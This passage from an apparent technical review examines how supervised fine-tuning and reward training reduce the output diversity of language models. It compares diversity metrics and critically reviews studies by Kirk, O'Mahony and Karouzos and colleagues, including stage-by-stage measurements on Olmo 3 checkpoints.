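| Score whole answers, then answers cut to a common byte length. Report how many prompts drop out. | The checkpoints change order after cutting, or most of the lost prompts are of one type. |
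| Remove reasoning traces and set a limit long enough for the model to finish. | Some answers are empty after removal, or one checkpoint's texts are many times longer than another's. |
| Keep the same number of usable answers per prompt for every checkpoint. | The percentage lost at SFT changes when you recalculate it from a random half of the answers. |
| For prompts with short answers, compare the sampled result with the model's probabilities at the same temperature. | The two disagree by more than sampling noise, which points to a top-p cut, an incomplete list or a difference in prompt format. |

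## Choosing a diversity metric

Every diversity metric contains a rule for when two replies differ, and that rule can change the apparent effect of SFT. If a model answers "Name a tree" with "Oak", "An oak tree" and "You could say oak", a metric that compares wording counts three different replies, while one that compares choices of tree counts one. Conversely, "You should take the job" and "You should not take the job" share almost all their words but give opposite advice. In Olmo 3, for instance, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity sometimes rose while semantic diversity fell.

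### Counting answers

When replies are short, a researcher can group those that give the same answer and work out each group's share of all replies, pᵢ. Answer entropy takes these shares into account, unlike the count of distinct answers:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero bits if every reply gives the same answer, and highest when all the answers are equally common. In the running example, the base model's entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 (oak) + 0.2 × 2.32 (pine) + 4 × 0.1 × 3.32 (the other four trees) = 2.32 bits. The SFT checkpoint's entropy is 1.16 bits and the final model's is 0.47 bits.

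Collision probability is the chance that two replies, drawn independently, give the same answer:

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

The base model's collision probability, C, is 0.16 + 0.04 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.24. The inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of answers from the temperature example. It is 4.17 for the base model, 1.85 for the SFT checkpoint and 1.22 for the final model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model with a target population, such as survey respondents, by dividing the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective answers as the target.

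Other researchers calculate the effective number as 2 to the power of the entropy, which gives 5.00, 2.23 and 1.38 for the three checkpoints. These figures are higher than 1/C because squaring a small proportion makes it close to zero, so rare answers add less to 1/C. A study should state which version it uses.

An effective number also doesn't show how the answers are distributed. The SFT checkpoint's 1.85 comes from a 70/20/10 split among three trees, but a 64/36 split between two trees would give the same figure. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers the effective number together with the share of the most common answer. The researchers asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and collected 750 replies, of which 80.5% compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons (the entropy version) was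 6.23. But 132 replies listed several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. Before comparing checkpoints, a study needs a rule for replies that contain several answers.

Small samples bias these metrics. Calculating C from observed proportions counts each reply as matching itself, which overstates the collision probability. Counting only pairs of separate replies avoids this. The base model's ten replies form 45 pairs, of which 7 match, so the corrected collision probability is 0.156 and the effective number is 6.4 instead of 4.17. For the SFT checkpoint, 22 of the 45 pairs match, and the effective number rises only from 1.85 to 2.05. Because the correction is larger for the more varied model, the measured loss of diversity after SFT grows from 56% to 68%.

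All of these metrics need a reliable way to group replies. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool and other everyday things in one word, eight times per prompt. Parikh ignored capitalization and punctuation, merged plurals and spelling variants, and matched the words exactly. This avoids a problem found in a pilot with free-form answers, where an embedding-based measure ranked ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content because of its verbosity and formatting. With one-word answers, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half of the models.

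Asking for a one-word answer can affect the results. When Parikh dropped that instruction, oak remained the most common tree, with 95% of answers instead of 94%, but the models ranked quite differently by how unusual their answers were (the rank correlation was 0.58).

NoveltyBench's metric, distinct_k, extends grouping to longer texts. A trained classifier judges whether two replies are functionally equivalent, and distinct_k is the number of groups among k replies. In the running example, distinct_10 would be 6, 3 and 2 if the classifier grouped replies by tree. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that the classifier is only 79% accurate, so another metric's agreement with its labels may show only that two models make similar judgements. distinct_k also gives a reply that appears once the same weight as one that appears nine times.

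### Comparing words

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. The distinct n-grams metric pools all the replies to a prompt and calculates

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) averages it over n from 1 to 5. The replies in the running example are one word long, so only n = 1 applies, and the values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

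To correct for the effect of length, EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct) replaces the total in the denominator with the number of different n-grams that a uniform random draw would produce. If C is now the total number of n-grams and V the number of possible ones,

EAD = number of different n-grams / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)).

If words are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V = 1,000, a sample of 100 words contains about 95 different ones and a sample of 1,000 contains about 632. Distinct-n falls from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the source hasn't changed, while EAD stays at about 1. The adjustment is approximate because real writers don't draw words uniformly. EAD also depends on V, so a study should report the value it used.

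### Comparing meaning

SBERT, short for Sentence-BERT, is a family of models that turn a text into an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Mean pairwise SBERT distance averages the difference from 1 over all pairs of replies:

distance = average over pairs (i, j) of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)],

where eᵢ is the embedding of reply i. With 16 replies there are 120 pairs. Tevet and Berant show that the same construction turns any measure of similarity between two sentences into a diversity metric. If similarity were 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the average would be the share of pairs that differ, which is one minus the corrected collision probability above.

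The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number. A researcher arranges the similarities of all n replies in an n × n table, including each reply's similarity of 1 with itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1 and show how far the replies spread in independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)).

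The Vendi Score of n replies is 1 if they are all identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. If similarity is measured by exact match, the nonzero eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix are the answer shares, and the score is 2 to the power of the answer entropy in bits.

The table applies these metrics to the running example. EAD uses V = 100, and the two embedding metrics use an invented similarity of 0.7 between every pair of different trees.

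| Metric | Base model | SFT checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, or distinct_10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer entropy (bits) | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| Effective answers, 2 to the power of H | 5.00 | 2.23 | 1.38 |
| Effective answers, 1/C | 4.17 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| EAD | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
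| Vendi Score | 2.39 | 1.59 | 1.21 |

All the metrics fall at both stages, but SFT accounts for 63% of the total fall in entropy and 79% of the fall in 1/C.

Embeddings can miss a reversal of meaning, such as the two pieces of advice about the job. NLI diversity addresses this with a natural language inference classifier, a model that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues report scores for which a value above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications, which corresponds to

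NLI diversity = 1 + (contradicting pairs − implying pairs) / all pairs.

A high score may reflect a range of opinions or a model that contradicts itself, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which. They did not use the metric for code.

### Comparing programs

Two programs can use different variable names but follow the same method, or look alike but work differently. A syntax tree represents a program's structure, with loops, conditions and function calls as branches. A program that sums a list with a loop has a different tree from one that uses a built-in function, although both give the same result.

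Karouzos and colleagues break each program's syntax tree into its subtrees and calculate the Jaccard distance between every pair of programs, which is one minus the number of subtrees they share divided by the number found in either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead uses the Zhang–Shasha edit distance, which is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other, adjusted for size. Only programs that parse have a syntax tree. Faulty programs can also differ from one another in many ways, so Karouzos and colleagues apply their metric only to correct ones.

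### Measuring diversity with a base model's predictions

The metric that Khoriaty and colleagues applied to OLMo 2 needs neither embeddings nor a trained classifier, only a base model that finds repetitive answers easy to predict. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose a base model to do the scoring, and use it for every checkpoint under test. Khoriaty and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-3B. They avoided instruction-tuned models because tuning could bias the scores.
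2. Place the prompt and all n answers in a single text, with labels such as "Response A" and "Response B".
3. Run the scoring model over this text and record the probability it gives to each token. For the k-th answer, add up the negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities and divide by the answer's length in bytes. The result, aₖ, is the surprise that remains after the prompt and the k − 1 earlier answers.
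4. Shuffle the answers, repeat the calculation and average the results for each position. Khoriaty and colleagues used between 25 and 100 orders in most of their experiments. The last average, aₙ, is the remaining surprise once all the other answers are in the context.
5. Score each answer separately, with only the prompt before it, to get its surprise per byte, hᵢ. Coherence is 2 to the power of −(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. It is close to 1 for highly predictable text and close to 0 for gibberish.
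6. Multiply coherence by aₙ to get the diversity score, in bits per byte.

Without the coherence term, random characters would count as extremely diverse, because earlier ones never help predict later ones. Coherence only partly corrects for this. Khoriaty and colleagues built sets of ten replies with known properties and scored them with Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows averages over five prompts, so the score can differ slightly from the product of the other two columns.

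| Ten replies | Remaining surprise aₙ | Coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Coherent texts of several kinds | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Random characters | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled words, several templates | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent replies mixed | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The metric correctly ranks varied coherent texts above paraphrases, but it gives its highest score to the mixture of coherent and incoherent replies. This is a serious weakness for measuring SFT, because a base model sampled at temperature 1 may produce such a mixture. Part of a fall in the score after SFT could then come from the loss of incoherent replies. Khoriaty and colleagues also calculated the spread of hᵢ within each set. It was largest for the mixed set, so reporting it for each checkpoint would help detect the problem.

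Scores from different scoring models are not comparable. GPT-2 gave the coherent texts of several kinds a higher score (0.26) than the scrambled ones (0.19), while Qwen ranked them in the opposite order.

### Testing metrics against people's writing

To test whether metrics detect differences in content, Tevet and Berant built sets of replies with known diversity. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks: finishing a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt taken from a film script. For each item, a worker wrote five replies that differed as much as possible in content, then chose one and rephrased it five times without changing its content. The original replies form a high-diversity set and the paraphrases a low-diversity set.

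The resulting benchmark, McDiv, has about 6,000 sets. Tevet and Berant test each metric by how accurately the best single threshold on its score separates the two kinds of set. Guessing would be about 50% accurate. Khoriaty and colleagues ran their metric on the same sets. In the table, SentBERT is the pairwise SBERT metric, and McDiv_nuggets is a harder subset of about 3,000 sets.

| Sets | Task | SentBERT | In-context metric | Distinct n-grams |
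|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDiv | Three-word prompts | 89.7% | 84.6% | 74.6% |
| McDiv | Replies to comments | 83.0% | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| McDiv | Story endings | 86.7% | 71.7% | 74.4% |
| McDiv_nuggets | Three-word prompts | 85.0% | 78.5% | 51.4% |
| McDiv_nuggets | Replies to comments | 75.8% | 64.9% | 50.7% |
| McDiv_nuggets | Story endings | 80.3% | 63.4% | 51.0% |

SentBERT is the most accurate metric throughout. Distinct n-grams is near chance on McDiv_nuggets because Tevet and Berant selected that subset so that the metric would not correlate with the labels. On the full benchmark, distinct n-grams classifies about three quarters of the sets correctly and slightly outperforms the in-context metric on two of the three tasks.

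Human raters did better than SentBERT in a smaller test with 200 sets per task. A threshold on their average ratings classified 95% of story-ending sets correctly, compared with 90% for SentBERT. For three-word prompts, the figures were 89% and 81%. Tevet and Berant also found that people tend to rate a set as less diverse when its replies are poor, so they told the raters to ignore quality. A study that uses human ratings to compare a base model with an SFT checkpoint would need to do the same.

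How workers built the sets affects the in-context metric. For story endings in McDiv_nuggets, Khoriaty and colleagues found that the first reply was more surprising in low-diversity sets than in high-diversity sets (1.154 bits per byte against 0.977). The scoring model had not yet processed any other reply, so diversity could not explain the difference. Workers seem to have chosen their more specific or dramatic endings to paraphrase, such as "He scored winner".

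This raises aₙ for low-diversity sets, which makes the metric less accurate, but it also lowers their coherence, which makes the metric more accurate. On these story endings, coherence alone classified 64.3% of the sets correctly and the full metric 63.4%, even though coherence doesn't compare replies with each other. Khoriaty and colleagues also chose their formula after seeing its results on this benchmark, so its accuracy may be lower on new data.

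The benchmark shows that SBERT distance can distinguish five short paraphrases from five different replies. The benchmark is weaker evidence about long answers from language models. Karouzos and colleagues also use a different embedding model from the one Tevet and Berant tested.

In a second test, Tevet and Berant sampled replies at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2 and checked how closely each metric followed temperature. For three-word prompts completed by GPT-2, distinct n-grams had a rank correlation of 0.91 with temperature, compared with 0.79 for human ratings and 0.74 for SentBERT. They concluded that temperature mostly changes wording. The choice of temperature may therefore affect a lexical metric more than a semantic one.

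### When different answers look alike

An average embedding distance has no natural cut-off between varied and repetitive answers. Jiang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that language models are converging on an "Artificial Hivemind", used a cosine similarity of 0.8 as their main threshold. In one of their tests, 61.2% of pairs of replies to the same prompt were above that threshold. Pairs of replies to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, so 0.8 looked extreme by comparison.

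Schaeffer and colleagues objected that replies to different prompts are too easy a comparison because they share neither topic nor format. They instead compared pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, using replies that Jiang's group had collected from 43 models. When they identified the ideas by clustering embeddings for 50 prompts, the median similarity between replies with different ideas was 0.72, and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. When a language model labelled the ideas for 15 prompts without using embeddings, the median was 0.70, and 20% of pairs exceeded 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 therefore does not show that two replies express the same idea.

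Even allowing for this objection, replies in the original study were more alike than different ideas would be. Their pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs (61.2% against 32% or 20%). Schaeffer and colleagues had no reliable human replies to the same prompts, so they could not say whether people would be more varied. The models in their comparison may also share a writing style, which would raise the similarity between different ideas.

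Comparing two checkpoints doesn't require a threshold, because the same prompts contribute similar overlap to both. The gap between 0.11 and 0.70 is still a problem when the base model sometimes ignores the prompt. Suppose 16 on-topic replies all express different ideas, with an average distance of 0.30 between them. If three of them drifted to unrelated subjects, at a distance of 0.89 from every other reply, the average would rise to 0.51.

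Embedding metrics can also rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the number of directions in which each model's embeddings spread rose by 66%. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

### Matching the metric to the question

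For prompts with short answers, entropy or collision probability with exact matching is the best choice. Exact matching is easy to check, and each answer's share of the outputs shows which answers disappeared after SFT. The study should also report the share of the most common answer.

For stories, advice and other long replies, the main question is usually whether the content varies. SBERT distance did best on human-labelled sets and takes little compute, so it is a reasonable default. Researchers should calibrate it on their own prompts by measuring the distance between paraphrases and between replies that readers judge to be different. The Vendi Score is easier to interpret because it can be read as a number of different answers, but it uses the same similarities, so any errors in them affect it too. Distinct_k or labelled ideas come closer to measuring the differences a user would notice,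 provided that people check a sample of the labels.

EAD is suited to studying stock phrases, within or across prompts, but it should not be used to measure content. On contested questions, NLI diversity can detect opposing claims that embeddings miss, but someone has to read the replies to find out which views have disappeared. For code, syntax-tree distance between correct programs shows whether a model still uses different methods.

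The in-context metric is a useful further check because it can pick up shared patterns that a fixed embedding model may not represent. Researchers should report aₙ and coherence separately, since a change in either can move the score. Any of these metrics can run on saved text, and Khoriaty and colleagues have published their OLMo 2 outputs, so others can apply a different metric without sampling again.

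## Comparing a supervised model with its reward-trained successor

The first controlled experiments on this question compared an SFT checkpoint with the model that reinforcement learning made from it. Kirk and colleagues published the best-known one in October 2023, when the evidence for a loss of variety was still mostly anecdotal. They trained both summarization models themselves, so they knew the two differed only in the reward stage. Other researchers have since cited the paper as evidence that RLHF makes models repetitive and SFT does not. The experiments support the claim about RLHF for one task but can't support the claim about SFT.

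### Models and tasks

The main experiments started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta. For the summarization task, Kirk and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short human-written summaries. They ran SFT once over about 117,000 of these examples, trained a reward model on about 93,000 human comparisons, and then ran PPO from the SFT checkpoint with a KL penalty. They froze the first 80% of the network's layers throughout to save computation.

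They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT checkpoint generates 16 summaries and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. This uses the same reward model as RLHF but leaves the SFT weights unchanged, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model's scoring from the effect of reinforcement learning.

For instruction following, they used models that the AlpacaFarm project had already trained from LLaMA 7B. They repeated the summarization experiment on OPT, another family of base models from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In each OPT run, they trained on roughly half of the Reddit data, chosen by post length, sentiment or forum, and averaged the results over these three splits.

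The diversity metrics were EAD, SBERT distance and NLI diversity, each calculated per prompt and across prompts.

### The loss in summarization

RLHF greatly reduced per-prompt diversity in LLaMA 7B on both EAD and SBERT distance. Kirk and colleagues published these scores only as charts, but they gave numbers for OPT. Each pair in the table lists the SFT checkpoint's score first, then the RLHF model's.

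| OPT size (parameters) | EAD per prompt | SBERT distance per prompt | SBERT distance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.80 → 0.15 | 0.46 → 0.12 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.45 → 0.13 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

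Per-prompt EAD fell by 80% to 91%, and per-prompt SBERT distance by 69% to 87%. The scores of the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, are close to the lowest possible. Its EAD was 0.07. A model that wrote the same summary 16 times would have an EAD of about 0.06, because only about one in 16 of its word sequences would be new. The largest model must therefore have given nearly the same summary every time.

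This extreme result may partly reflect the training settings. For some runs with the two largest models, Kirk and colleagues tried only one learning rate because of the cost. Diversity also seems to fall less in LLaMA 7B than in OPT. One chart plots per-prompt EAD for LLaMA on an axis from about 0.4 to 0.8, so a score of 0.07 would fall outside it.

NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully between the LLaMA models, but in OPT the per-prompt score fell sharply at every size, from 0.06 to −1.54 in the largest model. The LLaMA scores are all close to 0.9 and many OPT scores are negative, so the two experiments seem to have used different scales.

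### Weaker effects across prompts

The across-prompt comparison tests whether the RLHF model writes in a similar way about every post. With LLaMA 7B, the RLHF model scored slightly lower on diversity than the SFT checkpoint. Best-of-16 sampling scored at least as high as the SFT checkpoint on EAD and SBERT distance, even though Kirk and colleagues drew its summaries at the lower temperature of 0.7. The reinforcement learning itself must therefore have contributed to the fall, in addition to any effect of the reward model's preferences.

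Kirk and colleagues regard this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across prompts. The OPT results weaken the claim. SBERT distance fell by 0.10 in the smallest model and by 0.02 to 0.05 in the next three. In the largest model, the RLHF and SFT versions had identical across-prompt scores on all three metrics, although the RLHF version's per-prompt diversity had almost disappeared. It wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as those of the SFT version.

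### No clear loss in instruction following

Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity experiments on the instruction-following models and found no meaningful differences. They published no scores for these experiments and focused on summarization because its results were the most compelling. The abstract reports that RLHF reduces output diversity without limiting the finding to summarization.

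The researchers suspect that their metrics were at fault. The metrics were designed for short texts, often a single sentence, while answers to instructions are much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than other models, which can distort most diversity metrics. If this explanation is right, the experiments could have missed a real loss of diversity. Even so, the paper did not measure a loss on the open-ended requests that people send to assistants, and summarizing a short Reddit post is a much more constrained task. The instruction-following models were also trained differently, so the experiments differed in more than the task.

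### The test of the KL penalty

If the KL penalty preserves variety, a stronger penalty should preserve more. When two answers are equally likely after SFT and their rewards differ by 0.5, the formula for the RLHF optimum shows that raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 1 lowers the higher-reward answer's probability from above 99.99% to 62%.

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on summarization with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger values generally gave worse summaries, as expected of a model that moves less from its starting point. But they also gave lower per-prompt diversity, the opposite of the prediction. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation. At the exact optimum, a large enough β must return the model to the SFT checkpoint, whose outputs were much more varied. The trained models were therefore probably far from the optimum, and the formula is a poor guide to what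 PPO does in practice.

A more recent paper, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also argues that a strong KL penalty does not prevent the loss of diversity, even when carefully tuned. It makes the same argument about other common remedies, including early stopping and changes to sampling. It attributes the loss to the objective, which maximizes the expected reward of finished answers. Without a penalty, the best policy never gives an answer with a reward of 0.99 if another has a reward of 1.00. This would explain why RLHF narrows a model, but not how varied the model was when RLHF began.

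### The missing base model

Kirk and colleagues published no diversity results for LLaMA or OPT before fine-tuning. They used the base models only as starting weights, so it is unknown how much of any overall change in diversity came from supervised fine-tuning.

The published results for the largest OPT model are compatible with very different effects of SFT on diversity. The model's SBERT distance was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. If the base model had scored 0.50, SFT would account for 0.05 of a total fall of 0.44, or 11%. With a base score of 0.80, SFT would account for 47%. With a base score of 0.40, SFT would have increased diversity.

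The range is probably narrower for lexical diversity. The SFT checkpoint's per-prompt EAD was 0.79, and its score across 500 different posts was only slightly higher, at 0.87. Kirk and colleagues noticed a similar closeness in LLaMA 7B and concluded that the SFT model was already near the maximum. If the base model's summaries of a single post were as varied in wording as the SFT checkpoint's summaries of 500 posts, SFT would have lowered EAD by 0.08 and RLHF by 0.72, making SFT responsible for 10% of the total loss. The same assumption applied to SBERT distance, where the across-prompt score was 0.73, gives SFT 42%. RLHF therefore probably caused most of the lexical loss in this experiment, while the semantic loss could have been more evenly divided. These estimates fail if the base model often went off topic or wrote incoherent text, since its diversity could then exceed the across-prompt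 scores.

Kirk and colleagues' supervised stage was also mild by current standards, with one pass over human-written summaries and most of the network frozen. Olmo 3 Think's supervised stage used more than two million examples, mostly written by other models. Even a complete measurement of Kirk's SFT stage would therefore not establish how much SFT reduces a recent model's output diversity.

### How the result changed in citation

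In the slides for their conference talk, Kirk and colleagues label SFT "High Diversity" and RLHF "Low Diversity". The labels accurately rank the two models in the experiment, but "high" on its own can suggest that SFT leaves a model's variety intact.

The slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, give that stronger reading, stating that the loss of diversity "does not occur for SFT models". They cite Kirk and colleagues and a study of essays that people wrote with help from language models. Kirk's design can't show that SFT causes no loss, because that would require a base model whose diversity matched that of the SFT checkpoint.

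The difference affects the choice of remedy. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which adds an entropy term to the RLHF objective to favour a wider spread of probability. If SFT has already made outputs less varied than the base model's, this term has to restore the lost variety as well as preserve what remains.

### Measuring every step of the pipeline

In a 2024 paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled setup and measured how each step of a typical RLHF or instruction-tuning pipeline changed diversity. (EleutherAI's website lists the paper with "Model Collapse" in the title.) They also compared their models with some open-weight models. Because the design includes the supervised step, it addresses the gap in Kirk's.

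O'Mahony and colleagues distinguish token-level diversity, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token, from output diversity, which is how much its complete answers differ. A model can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose one model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability at the first of 20 tokens, and the rest of each answer then follows with certainty. Its average entropy is only 0.05 bits per token, but it gives two opposite answers. A second model gives two synonyms equal probability at ten of the 20 positions. Its average entropy is 0.5 bits per token, and it can produce 1,024 wordings, all with the same meaning.

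They found that the supervised step and the reward step affected these two kinds of diversity differently. This may be because SFT adjusts the probability of each token in a reference answer, whereas a reward model scores a whole answer. The finding helps explain the dispute over OpenAI's text-davinci models, in which some people compared next-token probabilities and others read complete poems.

The paper's summary does not attribute the overall loss of diversity to either training step. Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper as attributing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. This does not show that RLHF reduces diversity in general, because each step's effect depended on the kind of diversity.

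### What later studies confirmed and changed

Later studies agree that post-training reduces variety, but not that the loss always occurs at the reward stage. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks improved pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) while pass@k fell quickly, and neither reinforcement learning nor further training on the model's own answers restored pass@k. The paper attributes the fall to models concentrating on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer for each question.

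Further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each question on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If after further training it always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@16 falls to 40%. Kirk and colleagues tested no reasoning tasks, so their results do not conflict with this one.

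Story writing seems to follow a different pattern. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) measured a "diversity gap" in instruction-tuned models that wrote stories from prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues cite this as evidence that DPO is responsible. That agrees in general with Kirk that preference training can remove variety that SFT left in place, although DPO and PPO are different methods.

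*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* challenges Kirk's result more directly. It reports that preference-tuned models have greater "effective semantic diversity", which accounts for answer quality, than either SFT or base models. The gain came from a larger number of good answers, which were no more varied. Preference tuning did reduce variety in sentence structure. Kirk's metrics measure variety without regard to the quality of the summaries, so some of the variety that RLHF removed may have had little value. But quality can't explain the whole loss of diversity in OPT, where the largest model gave almost the same summary 16 times.

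The Olmo 3 measurements by Karouzos and colleagues revise the early picture most, because the stage with the largest diversity loss varied with the training data. The Think models lost most of their semantic diversity during SFT, while DPO had a larger effect in the Instruct models than in the Think models.

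## Three training routes from one base model in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 release contains three training routes, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, that start from the same base model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 13 of its 7B checkpoints. Besides the base model, they tested the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the Think and Instruct lineages, and six RL-Zero models, whose only post-training was reward training. Four of these are the Olmo 3 versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The other two are Olmo 3.1 versions for mathematics and code, which were trained for more steps.

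They concluded that the composition of the training data, more than the training method, determines where in post-training a model loses its diversity. Their measurements are strong evidence that semantic diversity can fall sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The conclusion about data is less certain, because Think and Instruct differ in much more than the number of models that wrote their training answers.

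### The loss at each stage

The study covers 15 tasks. For each task, Karouzos and colleagues averaged the SBERT distance between the 16 answers to a prompt, then expressed the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance:

stage change = 100 × (distance after the stage − distance before it) / base model's distance.

On XSum, which asks for very short summaries of news articles, the distance was 0.451 for the base model, 0.090 after Think's SFT, 0.064 after DPO and 0.092 after RL. The three changes are all percentages of the base model's distance, so they can be added: −80, −6 and +6 leave 20% of the base model's diversity. The next table gives the averages over all 15 tasks.

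| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so 16 answers from a final model are, on average, less diverse than two completely different answers.

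Think lost its diversity at SFT, as Karouzos and colleagues describe. They describe Instruct as losing its diversity at DPO, but it lost more at SFT (38 points) than at DPO (23 points), and the same was true in nine of the 15 tasks. DPO did remove far more diversity from Instruct than from Think.

These figures depend on the sampling settings used for the base model. To check the effect of their low temperature of 0.6, Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model again at 1.0, with top-p lowered from 0.95 to 0.7. Its average distance rose from 0.323 to 0.368, and they regard the gap of about 11% as modest next to a loss of 62%. The check is weak because a higher temperature adds variety while a stricter top-p removes it, and because they did not repeat it for any tuned model. It can't show how much diversity SFT would remove if every checkpoint ran at temperature 1.

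They also don't state whether they prompted the base model with plain text, worked examples or a chat template. Off-topic outputs may therefore have inflated its diversity score, probably most on open-ended tasks.

### Differences between tasks

Each group of three numbers in this table gives the changes at SFT, DPO and RL. "Kept" is the percentage of the base model's SBERT distance that remains in the final model.

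| Task | Request | Think | Kept | Instruct | Kept | RL-Zero kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Summarize a Reddit post | −53, −2, +1 | 46 | −24, −19, +1 | 59 | 93 |
| CNN/DM | Summarize a news article | −70, −8, +11 | 33 | −20, −53, −1 | 26 | 71 |
| XSum | Summarize news very briefly | −80, −6, +6 | 20 | −37, −44, 0 | 18 | 94 |
| HumanEval | Write a short program | −73, −7, +9 | 28 | −73, −4, 0 | 23 | 105 |
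| MBPP | Write a basic Python program | −72, +1, +1 | 31 | −62, −13, −2 | 24 | 94 |
| CRUXEval | Predict a program's output | −60, −8, +6 | 38 | −9, −63, −3 | 26 | 103 |
| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics problem | −64, −6, 0 | 30 | −39, +21, −37 | 45 | 95 |
| MATH-Algebra | Solve a harder algebra problem | −63, +5, +1 | 43 | −10, −42, −9 | 39 | 95 |
| MATH-Geometry | Solve a harder geometry problem | −46, +3, +4 | 62 | −9, −42, +2 | 51 | 92 |
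| TruthfulQA | Answer a question that invites a misconception | −66, −13, 0 | 21 | −8, −48, −12 | 33 | 99 |
| Alpaca | Follow a general instruction | −56, −7, +9 | 46 | −47, −15, −2 | 35 | 76 |
| IFEval | Follow a checkable format | −45, −7, +9 | 56 | −51, −5, 0 | 44 | 92 |
| WritingPrompts | Write a story | −56, −6, −1 | 37 | −49, −9, −4 | 37 | 100 |
| PRISM | Discuss a contested topic | −75, −3, +1 | 22 | −65, −11, −1 | 22 | 95 |
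| WildBench | Handle a difficult request from a real user | −52, −2, +6 | 52 | −61, −2, −1 | 35 | 89 |

For six tasks (HumanEval, CRUXEval, IFEval, WildBench and the two MATH sets), between 7% and 30% of the test text also appears in at least one training set, measured by matching 13-word sequences. This overlap does not explain the main result, because the average SFT loss on the other nine tasks is 66% for Think and 39% for Instruct, close to the figures for all 15.

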